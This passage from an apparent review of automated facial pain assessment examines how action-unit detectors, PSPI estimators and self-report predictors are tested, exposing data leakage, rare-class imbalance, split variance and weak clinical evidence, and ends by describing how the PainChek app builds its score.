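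On the DISFA videos, using the neutral image raised the average ICC with the coders from 0.59 to 0.67, and the ICC for AU6 from 0.55 to 0.67. A simpler correction, subtracting the program's grades for the neutral face from its later grades, left the average at 0.59, probably because a crease doesn't add a constant amount to the grade. It might raise the grade of a resting brow from 0 to 1 but leave that of a strong frown at 4.

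Feng and de Sa suggest asking users to pose a neutral face before they start. A patient with severe dementia may be unable to do this, and one who arrives in pain may have no neutral face to record. The team could not test the method on BP4D because the released clips are so expressive that most participants have no suitable neutral frame.

### Newer detectors and the missing eyelid grades

Wu, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAHBU*, compared several free toolkits with their own. For action-unit intensity on BP4D, their toolkit reached an ICC of 0.71 with the human grades and OpenFace 2.0 reached 0.69. Both scores are below the 0.85 that BP4D's coders reached with each other, though on a slightly different set of action units.

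Results for the other toolkits varied a lot between datasets. LibreFace, trained on DISFA, reached 0.75 on DISFA and 0.55 on BP4D. Its successor, LibreFace 2.0, had a wider gap, with 0.89 on DISFA and 0.54 on BP4D. Wu and colleagues ran these programs as released, so some of the DISFA test faces may have been in their training data.

Newer versions and larger networks sometimes perform worse. OpenFace 3.0 was better than version 2.0 at detecting whether a movement was present on DISFA (F1 of 0.73 against 0.48) but much worse on BP4D (0.28 against 0.70). Version 3.0 also no longer estimates intensity, so its output can't be used to calculate a proper PSPI. Wu and colleagues found that their own detector with 309 million parameters scored slightly lower than their detector with 86 million. They suggest that large networks fit the common action units too closely and learn too little about the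 rare ones.

BP4D and DISFA, the usual sources of intensity labels, have no intensity grades for AU7 and don't cover AU43. BP4D does record whether AU7 is present, so a program trained on it can learn to detect a tightened eyelid but not to grade it. A program that learned intensity from these two datasets alone would give a frame with only a tightened eyelid (7C) a PSPI of 0 instead of 3. Narrowed eyes without any other movement were the most common expression among the shoulder patients, so this error would affect many people who tighten their eyelids without raising their cheeks. The UNBC-McMaster archive does have AU7 grades, but its public release covers only 25 people.

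### Tests on familiar faces

Programs that estimate PSPI usually learn from that release, and the choice of test frames can greatly change their measured accuracy. Hammal and Cohn (2012), in *Automatic Detection of Pain Intensity*, trained a program to sort the frames into four levels of PSPI (none, trace, weak and strong) and tested it in two ways.

The first test used five-fold cross-validation, which divides the data into five parts and tests the program on each part after training it on the other four. The same people could appear in both training and test data. The ICC between the program's PSPI scores and the coders' was 0.85. The second test was subject-independent, with the program trained on 24 people and tested on the one left out, for each person in turn. The ICC fell to 0.55, and F1 for the four levels fell from 0.91–0.96 to 0.40–0.67.

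The first test was easier because neighboring video frames are almost identical. If frames go into the five parts at random, each neighbor of a test frame has an 80% chance of being in the training data. The chance that neither is there is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, so 96% of test frames have a near-copy in the training data, along with its score. The program can do well by matching a frame to its near-copy and repeating that score, including any mistake the coder made on both frames. It can also learn how high each person usually scores. Neither shortcut works on a new patient, so 0.55 is the relevant figure for a hospital.

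*Real-time pain detection in facial expressions for health robotics* (Dai, Broekens and Truong, 2019) describes a classifier trained and tested on OpenFace's action units, using equal numbers of archive frames with a PSPI of 0 and with a PSPI of 3 or more. The same people could appear in both training and test sets. The classifier reached 85% accuracy, but when the researchers made faces at a laptop camera, it classified every facial movement as pain. The archive frames without pain had shown mostly still faces, so detecting movement was enough to do well on the test.

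The team then added thousands of internet photographs showing other emotions and trained a neural network directly on the images. Its precision for pain was about 99%, but when tested with a camera, it classified every posed pain face as "no pain." All its pain examples had come from the same 25 people, and it had apparently learned to recognize pain only on their faces. These trials were informal and used acted expressions, but they revealed faults that were not apparent from the high accuracy figures.

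### Severe pain among the blank frames

Even a subject-independent test can overstate how well a program detects pain, because most of the archive's frames have a PSPI of 0. In a recent example, *GraphAU-Pain* represents action units and the links between them as a graph, then sorts each frame into one of three bands, the highest being obvious pain (a PSPI of 5 or more). Its accuracy was 87.6%, about five percentage points higher than labeling every frame "no pain" would achieve.

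For obvious pain, the category with the strongest expressions, the model detected 51% of the frames (recall), and 58% of the frames it labeled as obvious pain were correct (precision). The team does not say whether the same people appeared in the training and test data. If they did, performance on new patients would probably be worse.

The table compares this model with two invented programs, using the number of frames in each band of the archive.

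| Program | Accuracy | Recall for obvious pain | Average recall over the three bands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "no pain" | 82.7% | 0% | 33.3% |
| Correct up to PSPI 4, calls everything higher "mild" | 98.2% | 0% | 66.7% |
| *GraphAU-Pain* | 87.6% | 51.0% | 65.5% |

The second program has higher accuracy and average recall than the real model, but it never classifies a frame as obvious pain. It misses all 895 of the highest-scoring frames, which lowers its accuracy by less than two percentage points.

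The average error in points has the same weakness. A program that always outputs 0 is off by less than 1 point on average, on a scale that runs to 16. The average error would stay below 1 point even if every frame in the middle band scored 4 and every frame in the top band scored 16.

Blank frames also distort comparisons between papers. With four bands instead of three, the graph model's accuracy was 82.4%, against 56.5% for an earlier model, GLA-CNN. But GLA-CNN was trained and tested on a subset with many of the blank frames removed, which makes high accuracy harder to reach. On the full archive, always answering "no pain" would be correct about as often as the graph model was. The models' average F1 scores were much closer, at 0.44 for the graph model and 0.37 for GLA-CNN.

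### Training on synthetic faces

More examples of strong pain would help, but researchers can't ethically hurt people to get them. For *Pain in 3D*, Lin, Mehraban and colleagues (2025) instead generated 82,500 images of 2,500 invented people. They gave a neutral 3D face realistic skin, moved it according to chosen action units, and then added hair and a background. Each image's PSPI score follows from the settings of the 3D face, so no coder has to grade it. The score is correct only if the finished image shows each movement as strongly as the settings specify.

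The team first trained a model on these images. They then split the archive into five parts, with each person in only one part, and used it to train the model further and test it. They chose the model's design using only synthetic faces, so they could not tune it, even by accident, to the real test faces.

Training the model first on synthetic faces raised the correlation between its PSPI scores and the human coders' from 0.36 to 0.53. Using three neutral images of each person at test time raised it to 0.54. An existing model that also compares each face with a neutral one improved only from 0.54 to 0.55.

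Lin and colleagues' table of earlier results lists a correlation of 0.59 for Kaltwang and colleagues' 2012 program. Kaltwang and colleagues tested it by leaving out one person at a time, so it trained on 24 people instead of about 20. The two figures are therefore not strictly comparable, but they are no evidence that estimates from single images have come closer to the coders' PSPI in 13 years.

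For detecting frames with a PSPI of 3 or more, the new model's area under the ROC curve was 0.89, but its F1 was only 0.44. The F1 can be this low despite the high area under the curve because such frames are rare. Dai and colleagues count about 3,000 of them, or 6% of the archive. In 1,000 frames, a program that detects 80% of the painful ones and wrongly flags 10% of the rest would find about 50 of the 62 painful frames and raise about 94 false alarms, giving an F1 of 0.48. In a test with equal numbers of both kinds of frame, the same program would have an F1 of 0.84. A bedside camera would record mostly blank faces, so the lower F1 is the better guide to how the program would perform there.

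Lin and colleagues used no cutoff higher than 3, so their results don't show how well the model recognizes the strongest expressions, which were the main reason for making synthetic faces.

Taati and colleagues tested whether adding synthetic faces to the training data improves pain detection in older adults, the group that most needs the software. They used recordings of 95 older adults, about half of whom had severe dementia. The recordings appear to come from the collection that Browne and colleagues coded. A model trained on real faces had an average precision of 0.345, compared with about 0.125 for random guessing. Adding faces of 2,895 synthetic older people raised it only slightly, to 0.369. For people with dementia, average precision rose from 0.396 to 0.419, but the area under the ROC curve fell from 0.787 to 0.778.

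The synthetic portraits may be more useful for finding weaknesses. A version of the same model, already trained on the older adults' recordings, separated pain portraits from the rest less well for old faces (0.66) than for young ones (0.73), and less well for men (0.67) than for women (0.75). An earlier evaluation on a smaller set of real people found little difference between the sexes.

### The luck of the split

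Results also depend on which people are in the test group. In *Beyond the Fold*, Hinduja, Kaur and colleagues (2026) trained the same networks repeatedly on BP4D+, changing only how people were assigned to three parts, with no one in both the training and test data. They report that this reshuffling moved F1 by about 0.065 in either direction. The 17 published methods they list, from 2021 to 2026, differ by only 0.041 from best to worst.

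This comparison somewhat overstates the problem. The 0.065 is the average margin for a single action unit in a single test part, while a published score averages three parts and usually a dozen action units. If the three parts vary independently, averaging them cuts the margin to about 0.038. Averaging over 12 action units could reduce it further, to as little as 0.011 if they also vary independently. With a margin between 0.011 and 0.038, the improvements of 0.01 to 0.02 that papers often report for new detectors may still be due to chance.

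The uncertainty is largest for rare movements. AU4 appeared in 2.8% to 8.7% of frames, depending on the part of BP4D+, and its F1 ranged from 0.26 to 0.43. For AU10, which was present in most frames, F1 stayed between 0.89 and 0.92.

Both movements are even rarer in the UNBC-McMaster archive, and splitting it five ways leaves only about five people in each test group. Lin and colleagues' F1 of 0.44 had a standard deviation of 0.17 across the five groups. One unusually stoic or expressive patient could change the result considerably.

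### Moving to a new dataset

A hospital would use the software with people, cameras and rooms that its developers never saw. Hinduja and colleagues simulated this by training a detector on four datasets and testing it on a fifth. The table shows their results for the graded PSPI movements that both BP4D+ and the archive cover. The last column gives the F1 of a program that reports the movement in every frame, calculated from how often each movement occurs.

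| Movement | BP4D+: share of frames | BP4D+: F1 | Archive: share of frames | Archive: F1 | Archive: F1 if always "present" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AU4 | 5.8% | 0.343 | 2.2% | 0.095 | 0.043 |
| AU6 | 49.8% | 0.848 | 11.5% | 0.419 | 0.206 |
| AU7 | 66.3% | 0.852 | 7.0% | 0.224 | 0.131 |
| AU10 | 64.8% | 0.885 | 1.1% | 0.036 | 0.022 |

The detector did well on BP4D+, but labeling AU10 "present" every time would have given an F1 of 0.786 on that dataset. On the shoulder patients' faces, the detector was barely useful for AU10 and poor for AU4 and AU7.

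Despite the low F1 scores, the detector usually gave frames with a raised cheek (AU6) a higher probability than frames without one, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.84 on the archive. The scores were low largely because of the cutoff. The team counted a movement as present whenever its probability passed 0.5, although the detector had been trained on datasets where some of these movements were many times more common than in the archive.

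A hospital could choose better cutoffs, but it would first need coded video of its own patients. Differences in human coding may also explain part of the drop, since some datasets, such as BP4D, count traces of movement and others do not.

Dai and colleagues tested their most promising model on BioVid, a set of videos of people receiving heat at several levels. The model used action units and was trained on both pain and emotion images. It classified 57% of the clips with the strongest heat as showing pain, but also 42% of the clips with no painful heat. Requiring five painful frames in a row cut the detections to 39% and the false alarms to 28%.

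Unlike the archive's patients, many BioVid participants kept their eyes closed for most of the recording. BioVid's clips are labeled by the heat applied rather than by what coders saw, so some of the missed clips may have shown no pain expression.

### Matching the coder and measuring pain

Better detectors and fairer tests could close the gap between software and human coders without showing how closely either's scores track pain. Suppose coders' PSPI scores correlate with felt pain at 0.40. A program that reproduced those scores exactly on new faces would also correlate with pain at 0.40. A program that correlated with PSPI at 0.54, as Lin and colleagues' model did, would correlate with pain at only 0.54 × 0.40 = 0.22 if it had no other information about pain.

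A program could estimate pain more accurately than a coder's PSPI score by picking up something that PSPI leaves out. If a patient in pain opened her mouth but kept the rest of her face still, a coder would correctly give the frame a PSPI of 0. A software estimate of 3 would be closer to what she felt, but a test against the coder would count it as a three-point error. If a patient in severe pain showed nothing on his face, the software and the coder would both give a score of 0, and the test would count this as a perfect match.

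## Tests of software against self-report and known stimuli

Some teams test their software against the patient's own pain rating, or against the heat or electric current that caused the pain. Neither measure requires anyone to code facial movements, so these tests could show whether the software tracks pain itself. But both measures have their own errors, and several of these systems still use coded faces in training.

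### The error of a constant guess

The patients' VAS ratings in the public release of the UNBC-McMaster archive average 3.25. Liu, Peng and colleagues (2017) point out in *DeepFaceLIFT* that a program that estimated 3.25 for every video would be wrong by only 2.44 points on average. Its ICC with the patients' ratings would be about zero, because its estimates never vary. A low average error is therefore weak evidence of accuracy unless the ICC is also reasonable.

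### Estimating PSPI first, then the rating

Lopez Martinez, Rudovic and Picard (2017), in *Personalized Automatic Estimation of Self-reported Pain Intensity from Facial Expressions*, describe what they believe was the first program to estimate VAS ratings from the face. A neural network estimates PSPI for each frame from the positions of 66 points on the face in that frame and the seven frames on either side. A second model then uses the whole series of PSPI estimates to predict a rating from 0 to 10. They trained the program on 15 people from the archive and tested it on the other 10.

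With no earlier ratings from the test patients, the program was off by 3.67 points on average, and its ICC was 0.04. Always answering 3.25 would probably have done better, since its average error was 2.44 points, although that figure covers all 25 people. Poor PSPI estimates were part of the problem, since their ICC with the coders' scores was only 0.30. But when the team gave the second model the coders' PSPI scores, the error was still 2.65 points.

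This design doesn't escape subjective grading, since the first step learns from coders' scores and the second from patients' ratings.

### Adjusting for expressiveness

To allow for differences between patients, Lopez Martinez and colleagues gave the second model an expressiveness score for each person:

expressiveness = average of (observer rating + 1) ÷ (patient's rating + 1)

The score is the observer's pain rating plus 1, divided by the patient's own rating plus 1. If a patient rates the pain of a movement 7 and an observer rates it 3, the score is 4 ÷ 8 = 0.5. If another patient and the observer both give a 3, the score is 4 ÷ 4 = 1. The first patient shows less pain relative to what they report, so the model can learn to raise its estimates for such patients.

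With one rated video from each test patient, the error fell from 3.67 to 2.47 points and the ICC rose to 0.36. A second rated video made almost no further difference.

The face alone can't provide this score, because a blank face might belong to a stoic patient in severe pain or to someone who feels fine. Only the patient's rating can distinguish the two. A patient awaiting surgery could give a few ratings beforehand for use later, during sedation, but newborns and people with advanced dementia can't provide such ratings.

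Another weakness is that the score depends on how much pain the patient is in, because the observer's scale stops at 5 and the patient's at 10. If both report no pain, the score is 1 ÷ 1 = 1. If both choose the top of their scales, it is 6 ÷ 11 = 0.55, which makes the same patient appear about half as expressive.

The score also contains the patient's earlier rating. Someone who gave a 7 before may well give a 7 again, so part of the improvement could come from knowing that rating rather than from reading the face better. None of the programs the team compared simply repeated the earlier rating, the obvious baseline.

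One ratio can't describe every patient. Lopez Martinez and colleagues plotted observer ratings against self-reports for four people. The relationship was roughly linear for one person and absent for another.

### Estimating the rating directly

Liu and colleagues did not need earlier ratings. They labeled every frame with its video's VAS rating and trained a network to estimate that rating from the 66 face points. A second model turned ten summary statistics of the frame estimates, such as the average and the maximum, into a final rating. They personalized the program with each patient's age group, sex and complexion, which they judged by eye.

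In a subject-independent test that split the 25 people into five groups, the error was 2.18 points and the ICC was 0.35. Leaving out the personal details raised the error only to 2.24. The best version was also trained on observer ratings, so it still depended partly on human judgment of the face.

The most influential statistic was the sum of the frame estimates, which grows with the length of the video. Liu and colleagues suggest that longer tests tended to have higher pain ratings. If so, the program was partly using the length of the recording to estimate pain, and continuous monitoring in a hospital would not provide that information.

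*Automatic Estimation of Self-Reported Pain by Trajectory Analysis* (Szczapa, Daoudi and colleagues, 2022) reports a much lower error. The program divides the face points into eyes, mouth, nose and jaw and follows how each group moves. It estimates a rating for each region by comparing that region's movement with the training videos, then combines the four estimates. When the team tested one person at a time, the error was 1.61 points, and 1.63 with face points from a fully automatic tracker.

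The same method applied to the whole face had an error of 2.52 points, slightly worse than the constant guess. The way the team combined the four regional estimates may explain some of the improvement. They multiplied each estimate by a weight and divided the total by four, but the reported weights add up to only 2.77. If all four estimates were 5, the combined estimate would be about 3.5.

Lowering the estimates like this suits the archive, where half the ratings are 0, 1 or 2. It would also make the program underestimate severe pain, and the errors were largest for the highest ratings. Szczapa and colleagues give no ICC, so it is hard to tell how well the program separated patients in severe pain from the rest.

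### How much the coded face can predict

Xu and de Sa (2020), in *Exploring Multidimensional Measurements for Pain Evaluation using Facial Action Units*, avoided having to detect facial movements by using the human coders' grades. For each video in the archive, they took the highest grade for each of nine action units and the highest PSPI. A small neural network used these ten numbers to estimate four ratings: the VAS, the patient's word choices for intensity and for unpleasantness, and the observer's rating. A final step combined the four estimates into one VAS estimate.

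The team tested it on the same kind of five-way split. The error was 1.73 points, the ICC was 0.61 and the correlation with the VAS was 0.67. That correlation is well above the roughly 0.38 that Labus and colleagues found in their meta-analysis between pain behavior and ratings made soon afterward. One likely reason is that the archive includes tests of the healthy arm, which widen the range of pain.

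Summary statistics of PSPI alone did nearly as well, with an error of 1.76 points and a correlation of 0.65. PSPI therefore lost little of the information that this network could use. When the network also had the individual action units, it relied heavily on eyelid tightening, eye closure, and two actions that PSPI ignores, the lip-corner pull and parted lips. Brow lowering, which PSPI includes, was not very important.

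The patients' three ratings correlated highly with one another and less closely with the observer's rating. PSPI correlated more strongly with the observer's rating than with any of the patients' ratings. This makes sense, because coders and observers watched the same faces and neither could see pain that the face didn't show. Parted lips mattered much less for predicting the observer's rating than the patients' ratings, so the observers may have overlooked a useful sign.

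The network's estimate of the observer's rating, once rescaled, was closer to the patient's VAS rating (an error of 1.72 points) than its estimate of the VAS was (1.90 points). Observers probably apply a fairly consistent standard across patients, while each patient uses the scale differently. With so few people in the training data, observer ratings may be the better training labels, even when the aim is to predict self-report.

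| Method | Input | Average error (0–10 scale) | ICC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answering 3.25 | None | 2.44 | About 0 |
| Lopez Martinez and colleagues, no earlier ratings | Face points | 3.67 | 0.04 |
| Lopez Martinez and colleagues, one rated video | Face points and earlier ratings | 2.47 | 0.36 |
| Liu and colleagues | Face points and personal details | 2.18 | 0.35 |
| Xu and de Sa | Human-coded action units | 1.73 | 0.61 |
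| Szczapa and colleagues | Face points | 1.61 | Not reported |
| Human observers | Whole video | 1.76 | 0.66 |

Xu and de Sa give weak evidence for their conclusion that their model beat the human observers. The difference in error is 0.03 points, about the same as the variation between repeated runs of the model, and the observers had the higher ICC. The observers also used a six-step scale and were not trying to guess the patient's rating, whereas the model was trained on other patients' ratings.

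Averaging the model's estimate with the observer's was more useful, cutting the error to 1.48 points. The mean squared error was 4.61 for the model, 6.26 for the observers and 4.22 for their average. If the two sets of errors had been unrelated, the average's mean squared error would have been about 2.7. The actual figure implies a correlation of roughly 0.56 between them. Some faces apparently misled both the model and the observers, as a stoic patient's would.

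### Heat and electric current as labels

In an experiment with heat or electric current, researchers know exactly what they applied. BioVid, the heat collection that Dai and colleagues also used, has 8,700 clips of 87 people, each 5.5 seconds long. Every person has 20 clips at each of five levels, from no pain (0) to the strongest heat (4), and the researchers set the temperature range separately for each person. These labels probably come from a fixed schedule of stimuli, although Szczapa and colleagues call them self-reported, because ratings would hardly produce exactly 20 clips per level for everyone.

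Participants in the X-ITE database received heat and electric current, each at three strengths. *Automatic vs. Human Recognition of Pain Intensity from Facial Expression* (Othman, Werner and colleagues, 2021) analyzed 26,454 seven-second clips of 127 healthy adults from the database. Before the main session, each participant rated a series of stimuli, and the experimenters used these ratings to set the strengths for that person. They then applied each stimulus 30 times.

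This calibration is necessary because a temperature that one participant barely notices might be close to unbearable for another, so giving both clips the same label would misrepresent their pain. But calibration also makes the label depend on self-report. Suppose one participant asks the experimenters to stop when the pain is truly 9 out of 10, and another, who would rather avoid severe pain, stops them at 5. Each person's strongest stimulus gets the top label, so if software correctly gave them different scores, the test would count at least one as an error.

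Othman and colleagues suspect that some participants set their limits low to avoid severe pain. Others tolerated so much heat that the researchers had to cap the temperature to prevent burns. The label also stays the same through all 30 repetitions, even if the participant gets used to the stimulus or their skin becomes more sensitive.

On BioVid, a program that always answers 2 has an average error of (2 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 2) ÷ 5 = 1.20 levels. Szczapa and colleagues' program had an average error of 1.13 when tested on one person at a time, but its root mean square error, which penalizes large mistakes more heavily, was worse than the constant answer's (1.47 against 1.41). With a three-way split of the participants, it did slightly better, with an average error of 1.06 and a root mean square error of 1.36.

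Szczapa and colleagues cite a program that estimated heat levels from skin conductance, a measure of sweating, with an error of 0.93 levels. That program used the same kind of labels, so errors in the labels can't fully explain the poor results from faces. Some of the participants' reactions to heat didn't show on their faces.

### People and software on the same clips

Othman and colleagues asked two people to sort 3,706 of the X-ITE clips into seven classes: no stimulus, three strengths of heat and three of electric current. The observers were right 21.1% of the time, compared with about 14% expected from guessing.

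The best program was right on 27.8% of the same clips. It combined images from three moments in each clip with the predictions of a simpler program, which used action units detected by OpenFace and reached 26.8% by itself. Nobody appeared in both the training and test data. The advantage over the observers was statistically significant.

The comparison put the observers at a disadvantage that these figures don't fully show. They were instructed to infer the type of stimulus from the strength of the reaction, with the weakest visible reaction meaning weak heat, a slightly stronger one meaning weak current, and so on up to strong current. The software didn't have to follow this rule and could learn from thousands of labeled clips how reactions to heat and current differed, including in their timing. The observers had some training in recognizing pain but were not clinicians.

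The software's ability is clearer on an easier task with three choices: no stimulus, weak current and strong current. The same program was right 52% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. This task is closer to what a nurse would need to judge, but Othman and colleagues give no human result for it.

They also gave extra weight in training to clips that the program already classified with some confidence, on the theory that these showed a visible reaction. Accuracy on the full set rose from 27.1% to 27.8%. The weighting treated clips with little or no reaction as noise, even though the person in them may have been in pain. This makes sense for training, but it also shifts the program toward recognizing expressive people, much as training on coded faces does.

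Othman and colleagues conclude that the technology is ready for clinical trials against established pain assessments, but an accuracy of 28% in healthy volunteers is weak support for that conclusion. Both people and software scored low mostly because the volunteers' faces often showed little, since researchers can ethically cause only limited pain.

Known conditions can work well as labels for narrower questions, such as whether an expression of pain is real or faked. Othman and colleagues cite studies by Bartlett, Littlewort and others in which software made this distinction better than trained observers. The experimenters knew which expressions they had asked people to fake, so no one had to judge how much pain each person felt.

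### Recent challenge results

AI4Pain, a public challenge that began in 2024, uses electrical stimulation of the arm and hand. The low-pain stimulus is the weakest that a person finds painful, and the high-pain stimulus is the strongest the person can tolerate, so these labels also depend on what participants reported. In *A Unified Tokenization Framework for Pain Recognition using Heterogeneous 3D Modalities*, Gkikas, Khan and colleagues (2026) trained a program on 41 people, tuned it on 12 and tested it on another 12. Using video alone, it sorted clips into no, low and high pain with 57.0% accuracy. The organizers' own video program had reached 40.1%.

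Gkikas and colleagues also list an earlier video result of 55.0%, but *Efficient Pain Recognition via Respiration Signals* (2025) attributes what appears to be the same result to measurements of brain activity. If that is correct, the best earlier video result in their comparison is 53.7%. Adding brain measurements to the video raised the new program's accuracy only to 57.3%.

How good an accuracy of 57% is depends on how the team calculated it. According to *A Pain Assessment Framework based on multimodal data and Deep Machine Learning* (2025), the collection has 780 low-pain and 780 high-pain clips of ten seconds each, but only 65 one-minute no-pain recordings. If each clip or recording counts once, always answering "high pain" is right 48% of the time. Cutting the no-pain recordings into ten-second clips lowers this to 40%, and averaging the accuracy of the three classes lowers it to 33%.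 Gkikas and colleagues averaged across classes for the 12 people they tuned the program on, and probably for the test group too.

With the same number of frames per video, the program's accuracy was 41.0% to 45.3% on the tuning group, depending on its settings, and 57.0% on the test group. The test group had only 12 people, so much of the difference may be due to who was in it.

*PainFormer* (2025) reports that the no-pain recordings come from the start of each session. By the time of the painful stimuli, participants may have been tense, tired or sitting differently. A program could use these differences to tell the two sets of recordings apart without recognizing pain. Recording pain-free periods throughout the session would make this shortcut less useful.

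General vision-language models, which answer questions about images, can also be asked to rate the pain in a face without being trained on pain data. Castrillón-Santana, Freire-Obregón and colleagues (2025), in *An Evaluation of a Visual Question Answering Strategy*, tested a range of these models on three collections of emotional faces and found that some performed excellently. This doesn't show that a model's pain ratings would match a patient's, because naming an emotion is a different task from grading pain. The models could be tested directly against the archive's VAS ratings, with 2.44 points as the error to beat.

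### A program with no training labels

Parolini, Pires and colleagues (2026), in *The Face of Low Back Pain*, used no training labels and called their method "subjectivity-free." Their program divides the face into small rectangles and records the pattern of lighter and darker pixels in each. It averages the patterns from a short video of the person made before the task, then computes an index of how far each later frame departs from that average.

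The team tested the index on 30 healthy adults who held a back extension for 20 seconds at a fifth of their maximum force. In one session they had an injection of concentrated salt solution, which makes the back muscle ache, and in another they had a placebo injection of a weaker solution. The index differed significantly between the pain, placebo and pain-free conditions, with a moderate effect size of 0.59 standard deviations.

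This index has the advantage that no coder's grading can bias it, but it measures any change in the face, and a person must still judge whether that change reflects pain. Parolini and colleagues acknowledge that laughter would also raise the index and that the program is suitable only for controlled situations. Even in their experiment, pain made it harder for people to hold a steady force, so the index may also have picked up effort or head movement. Comparing it with a simple measure of head movement would help rule this out.

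Participants also rated their pain, and the ratings confirmed that the concentrated solution hurt more, with averages of 5.12 against 1.68 for men and 3.75 against 1.25 for women. Men reported more pain than women, but the index did not differ significantly between the sexes. With only eight women, this is weak evidence either way. The team does not report a correlation between the index and the ratings, so it is unclear whether people with a higher index felt more pain.

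The index's reliability figure, an ICC of 0.85, comes from two pain-free sessions. It shows that the index gives similar results when the same person repeats the task without pain, but not that it would do so when the person is in pain. Because the index has no pain scale, its error also can't be measured in points and compared with the error from guessing the same score every time.

### Choosing between the three targets

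All three kinds of label depend on human judgment at some stage, but their errors come from different places.

| Target | Main sources of error | What a good score on new people would show |
|---|---|---|
| Coded face | Coders' bias and random error, and pain that the formula misses | The software can stand in for a coder |
| Self-report | Personal use of the scale, and social pressure on ratings | The software can predict what similar patients would say |
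| Stimulus level | Differences in sensitivity, calibration and changes during a session | The software can judge the strength of a stimulus from the reaction |

Self-report is the closest of the three to the pain that clinicians want to know about, so it should count most in testing. A developer can still train a model on a different label. Xu and de Sa's result suggests that training on observer ratings can help a model predict self-report better than training on a small number of self-reports.

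A stronger test would use both self-report and stimulus temperature. Researchers could apply the same heat to one person many times, collect a rating each time, and check whether the software's estimate rises when the person rates the heat as more painful. Because the temperature would be constant, a stronger stimulus couldn't explain the rise. They could then compare the estimates for different temperatures that the person had rated the same. If the estimates rose with temperature, either the software was responding to something other than felt pain or the ratings didn't capture a real difference in pain.

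## Studies in patients and of marketed tools

Researchers have tested most pain-estimation software on healthy volunteers or on the 25 shoulder patients in the public release of the UNBC-McMaster archive. Some teams have also filmed people in hospitals, clinics and nursing homes, including patients who can't say how much pain they feel.

### Children, older adults and surgical patients

Prkachin and Hammal describe a 2015 study by Sikka and colleagues of children aged 5 to 15 at different phases of treatment for appendicitis. Software detected the children's action units, and a statistical model predicted pain from them. The area under the ROC curve was 0.84 to 0.94, which is encouraging for real clinical pain. But the phases of treatment may differ in more than pain, since a child who has just had an operation may also be drowsy or frightened, and either could change facial expression.

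Rezaei and colleagues filmed older people with and without dementia during physiotherapy movements that might hurt. Their program compares each frame with a reference frame. The area under the curve was 0.86 for people with dementia and 0.85 for the others, so dementia did not seem to make the task harder. However, the criterion was coders' PSPI scores, so the study did not test how well the program estimates felt pain.

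At Chiang Mai Medical School Hospital in Thailand, researchers used a smartphone to film 255 people with chronic pain for ten seconds each, from a meter away. Patients who could rate their own pain did so first. The team filmed the rest right after a movement that hurt them, and a trained assistant scored those videos with Pain Assessment in Advanced Dementia (PAINAD), a short observational scale. The software then classified each patient's pain as mild, moderate or severe. With the action units that earlier research had linked to pain, the best model was right 50% of the time. A different selection of action units, plus the patient's sex, raised this to 58%. The researchers concluded that the method was not robust. The two groups of patients differed in how their pain was rated and when they were filmed, which probably reduced the accuracy.

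A 2022 study by Fontaine and colleagues has a stronger design. According to *Facial Expressions as a Nexus for Health Assessment* (Sooriyaarachchi and Jiang, 2026), it involved 1,189 patients before and after surgery, used their own numerical ratings as the criterion, and tested the software on a separate dataset. A neural network that analyzed whole images estimated pain intensity with 53% accuracy, compared with 27.7% for a model that used only action units. Either the action units left out useful information or the software detected them badly.

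Other hospital studies report much higher figures. Cascella, Esposito and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence for pain assessment via facial expression recognition (2015–2025)*, summarize several of them:

- Park and colleagues studied 155 patients after stomach surgery. Their facial model identified severe pain with an area under the curve of 0.93, better than vital signs or an index of the body's response to painful stimuli.
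- Zhang and colleagues used 3,411 images from a group of 503 surgical patients and reached 0.898 for severe pain. (The review also gives 503 patients for a multicenter study by Heintz and colleagues, so one of these numbers may be a slip.)
- Tan and colleagues filmed 200 patients having surgery or other procedures and reported an accuracy of about 0.92.

The evidence from intensive care is more limited. Bellal and colleagues calibrated a device against expert assessments of 30 patients who could not communicate, so the device will tend to miss whatever the experts missed. Yuan and colleagues designed a program for patients on ventilators, whose equipment hides part of the face. The program outperformed the methods they compared it with.

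### How good these studies are

Cascella and colleagues covered 25 studies of adults. Their tables list each program's accuracy but not the pain measure it was checked against, so a reader can't tell whether Park's 0.93 means agreement with patients' own ratings or with an observer's.

The review rates 17 of the 25 studies as having a low risk of bias, eight as raising some concerns and none as high risk. These ratings seem generous. The team adapted a tool made for randomized trials and rated a study as low risk when it clearly reported its methods, data and validation, but such a study can still have a poor criterion. Rezaei and colleagues' study, for example, counts as low risk because they validated the program on the target population, although the criterion was a score of the same faces. Three of the studies are by Marco Cascella, the review's first author, though two of his co-authors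 did the ratings.

The review also makes it hard to tell how many programs passed a test on outside data. Cascella and colleagues call external validation scarce but don't count it. In the table column that records whether each study validated its tool, they mark all 25 as validated, including two that they criticize in the same table for lacking external validation. Ten of the 25 list the UNBC-McMaster archive among their data. One program told pain from no pain with 98.8% accuracy on the archive but only 78% on BioVid. Sooriyaarachchi and Jiang likewise found that most pain studies tested their models on the same dataset they had trained them on.

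*Survey on Pain Detection Using Machine Learning Models*, a 2025 narrative review in JMIR AI, lists the pain labels used in public databases. Six of its eight adult databases use the painful stimulus as a label. Only two of the eight, the UNBC-McMaster archive and a database of people with chronic back pain, include self-report, and they are the only two that contain patients. Four of the six newborn databases use observational scales such as FLACC (face, legs, activity, cry, consolability). A program trained on those labels learns, in part, to reproduce a nurse's or researcher's judgment of the baby's face.

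### How PainChek builds a score

PainChek is a phone and tablet app for assessing pain in people who can't report it, mainly those with dementia. *Pain in people with dementia is a significant contributor to increased professional caregiver burden* describes a database of 2,125,022 PainChek assessments of 89,230 nursing-home residents in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. Nearly 15,000 staff members made the assessments between 2018 and 2023.

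The app first scans the face, which took about ten seconds in an early version and three seconds in a recent hospital study. It checks for nine action units: AU4, AU6, AU7, AU9, AU10, AU12, AU20, AU25 and AU43. Each one detected adds one point. The user then answers yes or no to 33 items about the person's voice, movement, behavior, activity and body, such as groaning, guarding a body part, resisting care or sweating. Each yes adds another point, so the total runs from 0 to 42. The app classifies 0 to 6 as no pain, 7 to 11 as mild pain, 12 to 15 as moderate pain and 16 or more as severe pain.

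Unlike PSPI, the face part counts AU6 and AU7 separately, includes three mouth movements (AU12, AU20 and AU25), and ignores intensity, so a trace of brow lowering counts as much as the strongest possible frown. A broad smile with raised cheeks and parted lips adds 3 points if the app detects every movement.

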